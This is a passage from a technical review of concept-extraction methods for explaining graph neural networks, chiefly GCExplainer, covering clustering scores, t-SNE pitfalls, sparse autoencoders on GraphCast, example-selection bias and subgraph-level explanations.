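The labels help to explain this pattern. In Tree-Cycles, all six nodes of a ring have the label "motif", so a cluster consisting of one ring gets every node right. Such a cluster is useless as a global explanation because it describes only that ring, but this doesn't lower completeness. In BA-Shapes, a cluster of one whole house gets at most two of its five nodes right. If all the houses formed clusters like this, completeness could not exceed 65.7%.

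Hierarchical clustering reached 94.9% on BA-Shapes after PCA, so it can't have grouped nodes only by house. Each house has only one top node, and the score would stay below about 89% if no cluster were made up mainly of tops. Some clusters must therefore contain tops from many houses. The role count was zero despite these clusters, probably because it relies on the few drawings nearest each centroid. It is therefore weaker evidence against hierarchical clustering than it looks.

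The drawings do favour k-means elsewhere. On BA-Grid, hierarchical clustering had a completeness of 1.000, but its drawings were mixed and hard to interpret. On Reddit-Binary, it produced only clusters from one class, and the neighbourhoods within them didn't match. Purity also favours k-means, but the DBSCAN purity scores for Tree-Cycles are identical to those for BA-Shapes in all 16 shared settings, which looks like a copying error.

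### The extra role after t-SNE

K-means found one more role after t-SNE than on the raw activations, but completeness fell from 0.964 to 0.810. Magister and colleagues saw ten groups in their t-SNE plot, four of which mixed nodes from different classes. They also used plots of the activations to decide which values of $k$ to try, so a misleading plot could have affected the main results too.

t-SNE can mislead in this way, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show. They prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with clusters as weakly separated as we like and exactly the same t-SNE plots. The reason is that t-SNE turns each point's squared distances into shares that add up to one, and adding a constant to every squared distance cancels out. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 100 between them. If we add 10,000 to each,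 they become 10,001 and 10,100, which are almost equal, but the plot stays the same.

The order of the distances also stays the same, so groups in a t-SNE plot can reflect real differences in the network. But the gaps between them don't show how large those differences are. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often places distant outliers inside a cluster. In GCExplainer, an unusual node could therefore end up among a cluster's typical examples.

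### One concept per node

All three clustering algorithms put a node in at most one cluster. That suits BA-Shapes, where a node can't be both a top and a bottom, but an atom can be both in a ring and next to a nitrogen atom.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, make this restriction explicit by writing k-means as a form of dictionary learning. A dictionary is a list of vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, and the aim is to rebuild every activation from them as accurately as possible:

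$$\min_{u,\,v}\ \sum_i \Big\lVert h_i-\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{ij}\,v_j\Big\rVert^2$$

The number $u_{ij}$, called a code, gives the amount of $v_j$ used for node $i$. If exactly one code per node is 1 and the rest are 0, the best dictionary vectors are the centroids, and the formula becomes the total that k-means minimises. Other methods use the same formula with different rules:

| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
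| K-means | one code is 1, all others are 0 |
| PCA | codes can be any numbers; dictionary vectors are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative numbers in codes or dictionary |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small neural network computes the codes, and only a few are nonzero |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls the two underlying ideas "concepts as points" and "concepts as directions". A centroid is a point, and a node belongs to its cluster if the node's activation is close to it. With directions, a node can have several at once, each to any degree.

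To see the difference, suppose a network adds (3,0) to an atom's activation if the atom is in a ring, and (0,2) if it is next to a nitrogen atom. The two properties are independent and equally common, so there are four kinds of atom in equal numbers:

| In a ring | Next to nitrogen | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | (0,0) |
| yes | no | (3,0) |
| no | yes | (0,2) |
| yes | yes | (3,2) |

A dictionary of directions needs only two vectors, (3,0) and (0,2), to rebuild all four activations exactly, while k-means needs four clusters. With $k=2$, k-means separates ring atoms from the rest, because that difference is larger, and the clusters don't show the nitrogen property. With $k=3$, it also splits one of these two groups by the nitrogen property. Splitting either group is equally good, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network tracks nitrogen only in the group that was split.

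With ten independent properties, k-means would need 1,024 clusters, one for each combination, while ten directions would be enough. Even when $k$ is large enough, the reader has to notice that several clusters share a property. This may partly explain the poor result on BA-Community, where each node has both a community and a role. But directions only help if the network adds the properties together. If atoms with both properties had the activation (9,9), they would need their own dictionary vector.

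Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on image networks, using ten classes with 16,000 images each. On ResNet50, one of these networks, the relative error in rebuilding the activations was 0.66 for k-means, 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA. But k-means was the most stable when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, with a score of 0.08 (lower is better), against 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. Switching from k-means to a more flexible method may therefore describe the activations more accurately but make the results harder to reproduce.

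### Describing single neurons

The simplest set of directions is the columns of the activation table, called neurons. A layer that computes 20 numbers per node has 20 neurons, and several can be active at the same node. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) looks for a rule in words that matches each neuron.

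The search starts with simple properties, such as "is a carbon atom", "is next to an oxygen atom" or "has more than five neighbours". It combines these with AND, OR and NOT, keeping only the most promising combinations as the rules get longer. Each rule's score is the product of two numbers. One is the overlap between the nodes that fit the rule and the nodes where the neuron's activation is above a threshold. The other is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on nodes that fit the rule.

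Suppose a rule fits four nodes, a neuron is above its threshold at five, and three nodes are in both groups. Together the groups contain six nodes, so the overlap is 3/6. If the three shared nodes account for 80% of the neuron's activation, the score is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

Xuanyuan and colleagues applied this to networks with three message-passing layers. On MUTAG, one neuron responded to carbon rings and another to the NO₂ group, which GCExplainer had barely found on the larger Mutagenicity dataset. At least three neurons detected NO₂ in slightly different ways. On IMDB-Binary, whose graphs come from action and romance films, many neurons had a perfect score with rules based only on the number of neighbours. A neuron active at nodes with at most seven neighbours supported a prediction of "action", while one active at nodes with at most five supported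 "romance".

A rule is easier to check than a set of drawings, because anyone can apply it to a new node and see if the neuron responds. But the search can only find rules built from the properties on the list, so the researchers have to guess what might matter. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the neurons with the most influence on the prediction typically scored only about 0.5. Scores also fell with longer training, sometimes with no gain in accuracy, and in ten-layer networks they were lower in deeper layers. By this measure, the last layer is the hardest to interpret, even though it gave the highest completeness for k-means on BA-Shapes.

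Rotating the hidden space also changes what each neuron matches. Suppose the network in the example above added (2,2) for a ring and (2,−2) for nitrogen. The first neuron would then match "in a ring or next to nitrogen", and the second "in a ring and not next to nitrogen". Both rules are correct, but neither shows the two simpler properties separately. K-means would be unaffected by such a rotation because it depends only on distances.

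### A sparse autoencoder on a weather model

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, which don't have to align with the neurons. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applies one to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting model. GraphCast is a GNN whose 40,962 nodes cover the globe. It has 16 message-passing layers, each of which computes 512 numbers per node.

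MacMillan and Ouellette recorded the activations at layer 8 for weather data from 1979 to 2019, taken every six hours, which gave 2.39 billion vectors. Their autoencoder computes

$$\alpha=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha+b$$

The first step turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of codes $\alpha$, and TopK sets all but the largest few to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation from the remaining codes. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary vectors, called features, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The version they studied most had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 were active at any node.

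GraphCast's nodes have fixed places on the globe, so MacMillan and Ouellette could display each feature as a world map. Some features followed the time of day or the season. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. Others marked the pattern of the model's grid and had little to do with the weather. Molecules have no such map, but a user could draw the neighbourhoods of the nodes where a feature is strongest, as GCExplainer does for clusters.

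They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly rhythms too, so these alone don't show that the model learned anything. But the random model's features mostly marked particular regions, while the trained model's features followed weather patterns more closely.

In a stricter test, MacMillan and Ouellette used one feature at a time to predict where people had marked extreme weather on maps. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events found and has a maximum of 1. For tropical cyclones, the best feature scored 0.48 and the best single neuron 0.01. The gap was much smaller for atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), where a single neuron scored 0.30 and beat one of the autoencoders. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a weather pattern stays in place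 for days, and the best F1 was 0.1.

The size of the dictionary matters in much the same way as $k$. Autoencoders with 2,048 or 4,096 features detected cyclones better than larger ones. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that the larger ones split cyclones across several features, perhaps one for hurricanes and another for typhoons.

They then changed the cyclone feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At each of the 40 steps in the ten-day forecast, they multiplied only that feature's code by a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5. They also added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so that its errors wouldn't affect the forecast.

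Larger multipliers gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller ones weakened the storm. At a multiplier of 1.5, the storm grew without limit, but in all the other runs it kept roughly to its path and died down over land. For moderate changes, wind and pressure around the eye stayed in the balance that physics requires. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

This experiment shows that the feature affects the forecast, which neither a map nor a cluster drawing can show. It doesn't show that the feature contains a full model of a cyclone, because later layers may have restored the physical balance after the change, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge. They report no such test for the sea-ice features, so we know only that those correlate with the ice. Since they compared their features with neurons rather than clusters, we also don't know how well k-means would have picked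 out cyclones.

### Limits of directions

Sparse autoencoders also rely on assumptions, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* with artificial two-dimensional clusters. Two common designs are built to find concepts that a straight line can separate from everything else, and they scored an F1 of at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. A design that measures distances to learned points, much like k-means but with several points active at once, scored 1.0.

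The TopK design has a different weakness, which is that it allows the same number of features for every input. In GraphCast, a patch of calm ocean gets as many as a hurricane. Hindupur and colleagues found that this design rebuilt a concept well only if it allowed more features than the number of dimensions in which the concept varied.

Two concepts can also share nearly the same direction. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) trained GNNs on graphs containing rings of three, four, five and six nodes, with 250 runs for each type of network. They looked for the direction in the node activations that best indicated membership of a ring of each size. Each node had 16 activation values, more than enough for four separate directions. Yet in 87.8% of the GCNs that used mean pooling, at least two of the directions were almost parallel, usually those for triangles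 and squares or for pentagons and hexagons. With maximum pooling, which GCExplainer's networks use for whole graphs, the figure was 78.8%.

Many of these networks still classified the graphs accurately, because the steps after message passing separated what the node activations had mixed. In such a network, a cluster or feature that combines triangles with squares may accurately reflect the node activations, and a different algorithm or a larger $k$ might not separate the two shapes.

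## Do the pictured examples represent the whole cluster?

A reader can discover that a cluster mixes triangles with squares only if the drawings include both. GCExplainer draws the five nodes nearest the centroid, and the reader names the cluster after what they have in common. On Mutagenicity, 30 clusters contain roughly 130,000 atoms, so the reader names an average cluster based on about one in 870 of its atoms.

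### What the five nearest nodes leave out

The nodes nearest the centroid are typical, which makes them good illustrations but a biased sample. Suppose a cluster has 60 nodes with the activation (0,0) and 40 with (3,0). Its centroid is (1.2, 0), which is 1.2 from the first kind and 1.8 from the second. All five drawings therefore show the first kind, and the reader doesn't see the other 40%. The same happens in any cluster made up of two tight groups. If the groups have shares $p$ and $1-p$ and lie a distance $d$ apart, the centroid is $(1-p)d$ from the first and $pd$ from the second, so the larger group is always nearer.

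Real activations are more spread out, but Magister and colleagues report a case in BA-Community where the central example is incomplete. For a middle node of a house, the drawing nearest the centroid shows a house attached to the base graph. Only the drawings nearest the node itself show that the cluster groups together nodes from the same house.

Rare patterns are the most likely to be missing from the pictured examples, like the few houses with a link at the top that Magister and colleagues found only with their 2022 network. Borderline nodes, which are almost as close to another centroid as to their own, are also missing, although they would show where one concept ends and the next begins.

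### One neuron with three meanings

Top examples can mislead readers, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed for a language model. The model turns each sentence into 768 numbers, called neurons, and the researchers read the ten sentences with the highest values for a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels had characters pulling objects out of pockets and bags. Each set on its own suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

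To see how common this was, two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set was a top ten or a random selection.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions in the hidden space looked as meaningful as neurons. Across the four text collections in the study, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Even when people found a pattern in the top ten sentences, it fitted only about seven of them.

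Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each text collection occupies its own region of the hidden space, so the highest values in different collections belong to unrelated sentences. Nearby sentences in this space resemble each other, and a top ten often comes from one small region. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator finding 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

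This is not direct evidence against GCExplainer, whose examples come from the middle of a cluster rather than the far end of a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest looking for similar illusions in graphs. The second cause is a particular concern for GCExplainer because five nodes within a distance $r$ of the centroid are at most $2r$ from each other, so they may look alike even if the rest of the cluster is varied. A chemist can easily check for the first cause by running the trained network on a new set of molecules, assigning the atoms to the existing centroids and seeing if the old names still fit.

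Comparing the drawings with a random sample of nodes also helps. In BA-Shapes, 400 of the 700 nodes belong to houses, so five nodes picked at random include at least three house nodes 63% of the time. Seeing houses in most of a cluster's drawings is therefore weak evidence. Seeing the highlighted node at the bottom of a house in all five drawings is much stronger evidence, because five random nodes are all bottom nodes only about once in 1,600 tries.

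### Choosing other examples

The simplest remedy is to show randomly chosen members of the cluster. If a variant makes up a share $p$ of the members, the chance that $m$ random examples all miss it is about $(1-p)^m$. For a variant with a 20% share, that is 33% with five examples, 11% with ten and 4% with fifteen. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a similar approach for language models, in which 15 inputs are sampled at random from the 1,000 that activate a feature most. It also mentions earlier work suggesting that using more than the top five to ten examples helps little.

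Random examples may be harder to interpret. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), explanations of text neurons scored 0.240 when they came from top examples and 0.149 when they came from random ones. However, the random examples came from the entire dataset, including inputs that hardly activated the neuron, and the test used only top examples. The result is therefore weak evidence about random members of a cluster.

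A single random draw of examples can also mislead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in two language models. One AI model described each feature and another scored the description on examples. For one type of score on the smaller language model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. With three of the four types of score, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring in another. Someone naming clusters of nodes should likewise check each name against a second draw.

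Magister and colleagues suggest comparing the cluster members nearest the centroid with those farthest from it. This shows how much a cluster varies, but the farthest members may be outliers, and their drawings don't show how common each variant is. A compromise is to sort the members by distance from the centroid and draw members at regular intervals from the centre to the edge.

Another option is to keep the examples but draw only the largest subgraph they share, which would remove stray links. Magister and colleagues judged this in 2022 to be extremely demanding computationally, even for small graphs, because, as with edit distance, it requires matching the nodes of one drawing to those of another. The result could also hide variation, because one unusual example shrinks the part that all of them share.

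### The radius and the receptive field

The drawing of a node's neighbourhood can be misleading even when the node is representative of its cluster. In their 2022 experiments, Magister and colleagues chose the display radius to fit the planted motif, so it often differed from the number of message-passing layers.

| Dataset | Layers | Display radius | Effect on the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 2 | omits nodes 3 and 4 steps away |
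| BA-Community | 6 | 2 | omits nodes 3 to 6 steps away |
| Tree-Grid | 7 | 4 | omits nodes 5 to 7 steps away |
| BA-Grid, Mutagenicity, Reddit-Binary | 4 | 4 | matches the receptive field |
| Tree-Cycles | 3 | 4 | adds nodes the network cannot use |

A drawing can omit a large part of a node's neighbourhood. In Tree-Grid, ignoring the grids and random links, 255 nodes of the binary tree lie within seven steps of its root, but a drawing with a radius of 4 around the root shows only 31 of them.

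Distant nodes usually have less influence, but leaving them out can still matter. In the earlier row A–B–C–D, with every feature and weight set to 1, A has an activation of 0.89 after three rounds and B has 1.09. A drawing of A with a radius of 1 shows only A and B. If they were the whole graph, both would have an activation of 1.00, so leaving out C and D moves A more than halfway to B's original value. One reason is that B appears to have one neighbour instead of two, and a GCN uses this number to scale its messages. A user can test any drawing by running the network on the drawn part alone and checking whether the node stays in its cluster.

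Even when the radius matches the number of layers, the picture can show structure that the network cannot detect. Suppose a network has two layers and we draw the neighbourhood of one atom in a ring of five carbon atoms, with a radius of 2. The two outermost atoms are each two steps from the centre, and the link between them closes the ring. A message that crossed this link would need three rounds to reach the centre, so the network cannot use it to tell that the ring is closed, although a chemist would notice the ring first. In a GCN the link still affects the activation through the outer atoms' neighbour counts, but linking each of them to some other atom would have the same effect.

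A user could show which links mattered by running GNNExplainer on each example and shading the links it selects, but each drawing would need a separate search.

### Testing a name on every member

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023), in *GCI*, propose a way to check a name instead of relying on the pictures. GCI stands for Graph Concept Interpretation. The user writes the proposed meaning of a cluster as a function $h$ that returns 1 if a graph has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. The alignment between the cluster $G$ and this interpretation is the share of members with the property:

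$$q(G,h)=\frac{|\{g\in G : h(g)=1\}|}{|G|}$$

If 180 of the 200 graphs in a cluster have blue nodes, the property "has blue nodes" scores 0.9. Unlike purity, this score is calculated from every member of the cluster and doesn't require edit distances. Kazhdan and colleagues cluster whole graphs, but the same formula works for clusters of nodes, using a property such as "has exactly two neighbours".

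Kazhdan and colleagues tested the alignment measure on 1,000 artificial graphs, of which 500 were blue, 250 red and 250 yellow. A GCN learned to separate blue graphs from the rest with 100% accuracy. GCExplainer, set to three clusters, produced clusters that matched the three colours almost perfectly. In one test, they then moved 20% of the graphs to other clusters at random, and in another they shuffled all the graphs among the clusters. Alignment was much lower in both cases.

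We can estimate how much lower the score should be. After a full shuffle, every cluster is about half blue, so "blue" scores around 0.5 everywhere. If the 20% spread evenly over the other two clusters, the blue cluster keeps 400 blue graphs and gains 50 others, so it scores 0.89. The red cluster keeps 200 and gains 75, so it scores 0.73. Five drawings near the original centroids would look the same as before, because the misplaced graphs would be far from them. The test is easy, though, because colour is an input feature and the researchers knew the right number of clusters.

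The score also has a serious weakness, which is that a property common to the whole dataset scores highly in every cluster. Suppose a cluster has 100 of a dataset's 1,000 nodes, and we compare two properties:

| | Common property | Distinctive property |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes with it in the cluster | 98 | 90 |
| Nodes with it in the dataset | 950 | 110 |
| Alignment | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | 0.10 | 0.75 |

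Alignment favours the common property, even though that property hardly distinguishes the cluster from the other nodes. Overlap, which was part of Xuanyuan and colleagues' score for neurons, also accounts for the nodes outside the cluster that have the property. The distinctive property has an overlap of $90/(100+110-90)=0.75$. Most work on explaining single neurons uses overlap or a variant of it, according to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023).

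Another of Kazhdan and colleagues' experiments has the same problem. Half of the graphs were red, and 80% of the red ones had an attached square. With three clusters, GCExplainer separated the red graphs with a square from those without. "Red" describes both clusters well but doesn't distinguish them. However, Kazhdan and colleagues display the scores for all clusters and properties in one grid, so a careful reader can spot a property that scores highly in several clusters.

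### Functional groups and the blood-brain barrier

Kazhdan and colleagues also applied their method to BBBP, the blood-brain barrier dataset. They wrote seven functions, six for chemical groups such as hydroxyl and ketone and one for aromatic rings. Hydroxyl, ketone and aromatic rings matched some clusters in both classes. Chlorine strongly matched one cluster of molecules that cross the barrier. According to the main text, it matched no cluster of molecules that don't cross, but in the appendix they describe one of these clusters as an outlier molecule that does match chlorine. If a cluster contains a single molecule, every property scores 0 or 1, so the scores are hard to judge without the cluster sizes.

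The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label from the seven yes-or-no answers alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the GCN. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random molecule that crosses the barrier above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The seven answers therefore recover about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing.

Kazhdan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the functional groups represent the task well, but the result doesn't validate the clusters. The classifier took its answers directly from the molecules and used neither the clusters nor the network's activations. A chemist could have obtained the same 0.76 without training a GNN.

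### Representative nodes with written rules

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the centroid with exemplars, which are nodes that represent many others, and describes each exemplar's group in words instead of drawings.

Each training node first lists the five nodes nearest to it in the hidden space, counting only nodes for which the network predicts the same class. Let $R(v)$ be the set of nodes that have $v$ on their list. A set of exemplars $A$ then covers this share of the training nodes $V$:

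$$\Pi(A)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in A}R(v)\right|}{|V|}$$

The program repeatedly adds the node that increases coverage most, and stops when coverage reaches 95%. Suppose nodes 1 to 4 list node X, nodes 3 to 5 list Y, and nodes 5 and 6 list Z. The program picks X first. It then picks Z, which adds two new nodes, over Y, which adds only one. This discourages near-duplicates, which choosing the five nodes nearest a centroid can easily produce. Finding the best set is too slow in general, but Armgaan and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches at least 63% of the best coverage for the same number of exemplars.

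For each exemplar, a language model is given 50 random nodes from $R(v)$ and 50 from outside it, and writes a short program to tell them apart. It is then given the program's mistakes and revises the program up to five times. The examples include both random members and non-members, which GCExplainer's display lacks. The language model then translates the final program into a plain-language rule. The explanation of a class joins the rules of all its exemplars with OR.

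Across eight datasets, the rules matched the network's predictions with a fidelity of 0.78 to 0.93. The three competing methods never exceeded 0.56 and often ran out of memory or produced no usable rule, but those methods were designed for classifying whole graphs.

The rules can still miss much of a class. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, fidelity was 0.78 but recall was 0.58, so the rules missed about 42% of the nodes they should have matched. On BA-Shapes, where recall was 0.91, the rule for house tops requires links to two middle nodes and no other links. This excludes houses with a stray link at the top, which do not appear in GCExplainer's drawings either.

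The rules also rely on the network's predictions for neighbouring nodes. For example, a bottom node is defined as a node linked to exactly one middle node and one other bottom node. To apply this rule, a user first needs the network's predictions of which neighbours are middle and bottom nodes, so the rule doesn't explain how the network recognises a house.

This reliance did help in one case. In Questions, a network of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but the rule described their neighbours as mostly inactive. Armgaan and colleagues checked the predictions and found that the GNN had wrongly labelled many of those neighbours inactive, so the rule matched what the GNN had predicted.

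### What users prefer and what they understand

Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering to choose between text and subgraph versions of the same explanation. Each person answered five questions, and 200 of the 300 answers favoured text. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out of the text any node features, which a drawing can't easily show. For one question they deliberately chose a small, simple subgraph. On that question, 36 people preferred the text and 24 the subgraph, a difference that could be due to chance. Text may therefore have less of an advantage over small drawings, such as one of a house.

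The survey measured preference rather than understanding. Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers, and were never asked to predict what the network would do with a new node. In the *GraphXAIN* (2024) survey, 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners likewise rated GNNExplainer's output, a written narrative and a combination of the two on qualities such as satisfaction and convincingness. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) came closer to testing the content of explanations by asking people how well a subgraph reproduced a prediction and how much a removed part mattered. But these were still ratings, and people can be convinced by an explanation that is wrong.

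*Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports from practical experience that end users usually find subgraph explanations hard to understand, and warns that people who know the subject well may overlook missing parts of an explanation. Magister and colleagues knew that BA-Shapes contained houses, so they may have found the drawings clearer than a newcomer would. Researchers could test what newcomers learn by showing them a cluster's five drawings and asking which of several new nodes belong to it, including borderline members and nodes from neighbouring clusters.

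## Can node clusters explain a prediction about a whole graph?

When a GNN classifies whole graphs, a user wants to know why a particular molecule or discussion thread got its label. GCExplainer's clusters describe single nodes, so the user still has to work out how the clusters of a graph's nodes relate to the graph's prediction.

### Counting the nodes in each cluster

In 2021, Magister and colleagues proposed assigning every node of the graph to its cluster, counting the nodes in each cluster, and treating the largest clusters as the explanation. They tried this on one molecule from Mutagenicity and one thread from Reddit-Binary.

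The molecule has 53 atoms in 6 of the 30 clusters. The largest cluster covers 33 of them, and its drawing shows a row of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached. This drawing and the one for the second largest cluster together suggest a ring, which Magister and colleagues take as the reason for the prediction. GNNExplainer's subgraph for the same molecule also contains the rings and other atoms. In the thread, 42 of the 52 users belong to one cluster, which Magister and colleagues interpret as people reacting to a topic.

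These counts describe what a graph is made of, which may have little to do with its label. Carbon atoms bonded to hydrogen, for example, occur in both classes. An NO₂ group has only three atoms, about 6% of this molecule, so it would rank near the bottom of the list even if the network relied on it entirely.

### How one node can decide the outcome

GCExplainer's networks use maximum pooling, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 nodes have the activation (1,0) and one node has (0,5). The table shows the pooled vector when we leave some activations out of the pooling.

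| Activations pooled | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 51 | (1, 5) | (0.98, 0.10) |
| One of the 50, and the odd one | (1, 5) | (0.50, 2.50) |
| The 50 without the odd one | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With maximum pooling, 50 identical nodes have the same effect as one, so the network discards cluster size. If the last layer predicts "mutagenic" whenever the second number is above 2, the odd node determines the prediction, although its cluster covers only 2% of the graph.

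Thirty of the molecule's 53 atoms are enough to supply all the maxima in the Mutagenicity network, so we could leave at least 23 atoms out of the pooling step without changing the prediction.

A cluster's frequency affects the mean, but a small cluster can still decide the prediction. If the last layer multiplies the second number by 20 and subtracts the first, the result is 0.98 with the odd node and −1 without it. A single node is less able to change the prediction in a larger graph, because the odd node's contribution to the mean falls from 0.10 among 51 nodes to 0.01 among 501.

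### Why clusters of pooled vectors were hard to read

Another option is to cluster the pooled vectors, so that each cluster contains whole graphs. Magister and colleagues tried this on Reddit-Binary too. A pooled vector doesn't belong to any particular node, so there is no neighbourhood to draw around it. The reader gets a set of complete threads, averaging 430 users each, and has to work out what they share. A program could look for the largest common subgraph, but this is the same slow matching problem that limits GNNExplainer's class summaries.

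In Magister and colleagues' k-means results on the raw activations, completeness was lower for pooled vectors (0.375 to 0.500) than for node activations (0.924 to 0.969), although they write that the pooled vectors seemed to give more complete concepts. The low scores are not very reliable, because values such as 0.429 and 0.375 look like 3/7 and 3/8, which suggests that the test covered only a handful of graphs.

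In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister and colleagues note that earlier work found no meaningful structure after pooling. They attribute this to mean pooling diluting the signals of important nodes. That can't explain the GCExplainer results, because those networks used max pooling.

### Describing a graph by its concept frequencies

The original completeness score has a related weakness, since it predicts a graph's label from the cluster of a single node. In April 2026, Magister and Liò proposed giving the decision tree the number of times each concept occurs in the graph. They considered recording only whether each concept is present, but some tasks depend on counting. In the artificial dataset STARS, for example, the label depends on whether a random graph has one, two, or three to four stars attached. If one concept is "centre of a star", the tree can separate the classes by its count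 but not by its presence, since every graph has at least one star.

The table compares the two versions of the score on similar networks, both with a built-in clustering step. The task in Grid is to predict whether a graph contains a 3-by-3 grid, and in House-Colour it is to predict whether the graph contains a blue or a green house.

| Dataset | Completeness from one node (%) | Completeness from frequencies (%) |
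|---|---|---|
| Grid | 70.4 | 91.4 |
| STARS | 47.8 | 97.1 |
| House-Colour | 55.3 | 97.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| Reddit-Binary | 69.7 | 79.6 |

The comparison is rough because the scores come from separately trained networks. However, the networks in the right-hand column were less accurate on all five datasets, so higher accuracy can't explain their higher completeness.

The new score improves on the 2021 recipe because the tree can use a rare concept if its count separates the classes. Its flaw is that it can be above chance even when the concepts reveal only the size of the graph, as in Magister and Liò's results for the graph attention network (GAT). A GAT can't distinguish the featureless nodes of STARS, so they all get the same concept, and the list of frequencies gives only the number of nodes in the graph. The GAT's accuracy was no better than guessing among the three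 classes, but its completeness was 54.67% in every run, so the tree must have predicted labels from graph size.

The same probably happened on Reddit-Binary, where the GAT had 48% accuracy and 69% completeness. On Grid its completeness was 49.75%, so graph size does not help predict the label there. Predicting the label from the number of nodes alone would be a useful baseline for completeness.

A tree that uses counts may also rely on information that the network loses in pooling. Completeness can therefore exceed accuracy, as it did for the graph convolutional network on Reddit-Binary (79.6% against 73.0%). A high completeness score means the concept counts predict the label, but the network may have made its prediction in another way.

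### The Subgraph Concept Network

Magister and colleagues built the Subgraph Concept Network (SCN), also published in April 2026, to keep the parts of a graph separate through pooling. It works as follows:

1. Message-passing layers compute an activation for every node, and a built-in clustering step turns it into a node concept.
2. A further layer gives each node $K$ shares that add up to one. The share $c_{ik}$ is the degree to which node $i$ belongs to subgraph $k$. The user chooses $K$.
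3. For each subgraph, the network multiplies every node's vector by its share, and weakens links between nodes with different shares. A separate set of message-passing layers then processes each of the $K$ weighted copies of the graph.
4. The network pools each copy into one vector, which a clustering step turns into a subgraph concept.
5. A small network computes an importance score between 0 and 1 for each subgraph.
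6. The $K$ scores together form the description of the graph, from which the last layers predict the label.

The pooling in step 4 is a weighted mean:

$$h_k=\frac{\sum_i h_{ik}}{\sum_i c_{ik}+\epsilon}$$

Here $h_{ik}$ is the weighted vector of node $i$ in copy $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example with 51 nodes, suppose the odd node has a share of 0.9 in the second subgraph and each of the others has 0.01. If we ignore the extra layers, the odd node stands out in this subgraph's pooled vector, which is (0.36, 3.21), compared with (0.98, 0.10) for a plain mean.

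Training rewards correct predictions and four other properties. Each node should belong mostly to one subgraph, linked nodes should belong to the same one, and the network should use all $K$ subgraphs. Similar nodes in different graphs should also go to the subgraph with the same number. This matters because the last layers receive the scores in a fixed order, so if a grid were subgraph 1 in one graph and subgraph 2 in another, its score would be in a different position.

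The SCN matched or slightly beat the accuracy of a simpler network with mean pooling on five of six datasets. In the sixth, Grid-House, the task is to decide whether a graph contains exactly one of two motifs, a grid or a house. The SCN reached 89.5% on it, and the simpler network reached 80.4%. GIP, an earlier network that compares parts of a graph with learned patterns, scored 100% on Grid-House but did worse than the SCN on the two real-world datasets.

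The completeness scores are more revealing:

| Dataset | SCN accuracy (%) | Completeness, subgraph concepts (%) | Completeness, graph-level concepts (%) | Completeness, subgraph concepts and importance scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.40 | 61.60 | 93.55 | 97.60 |
| Grid-House | 89.50 | 57.40 | 69.80 | 82.30 |
| STARS | 99.13 | 76.47 | 89.13 | 98.07 |
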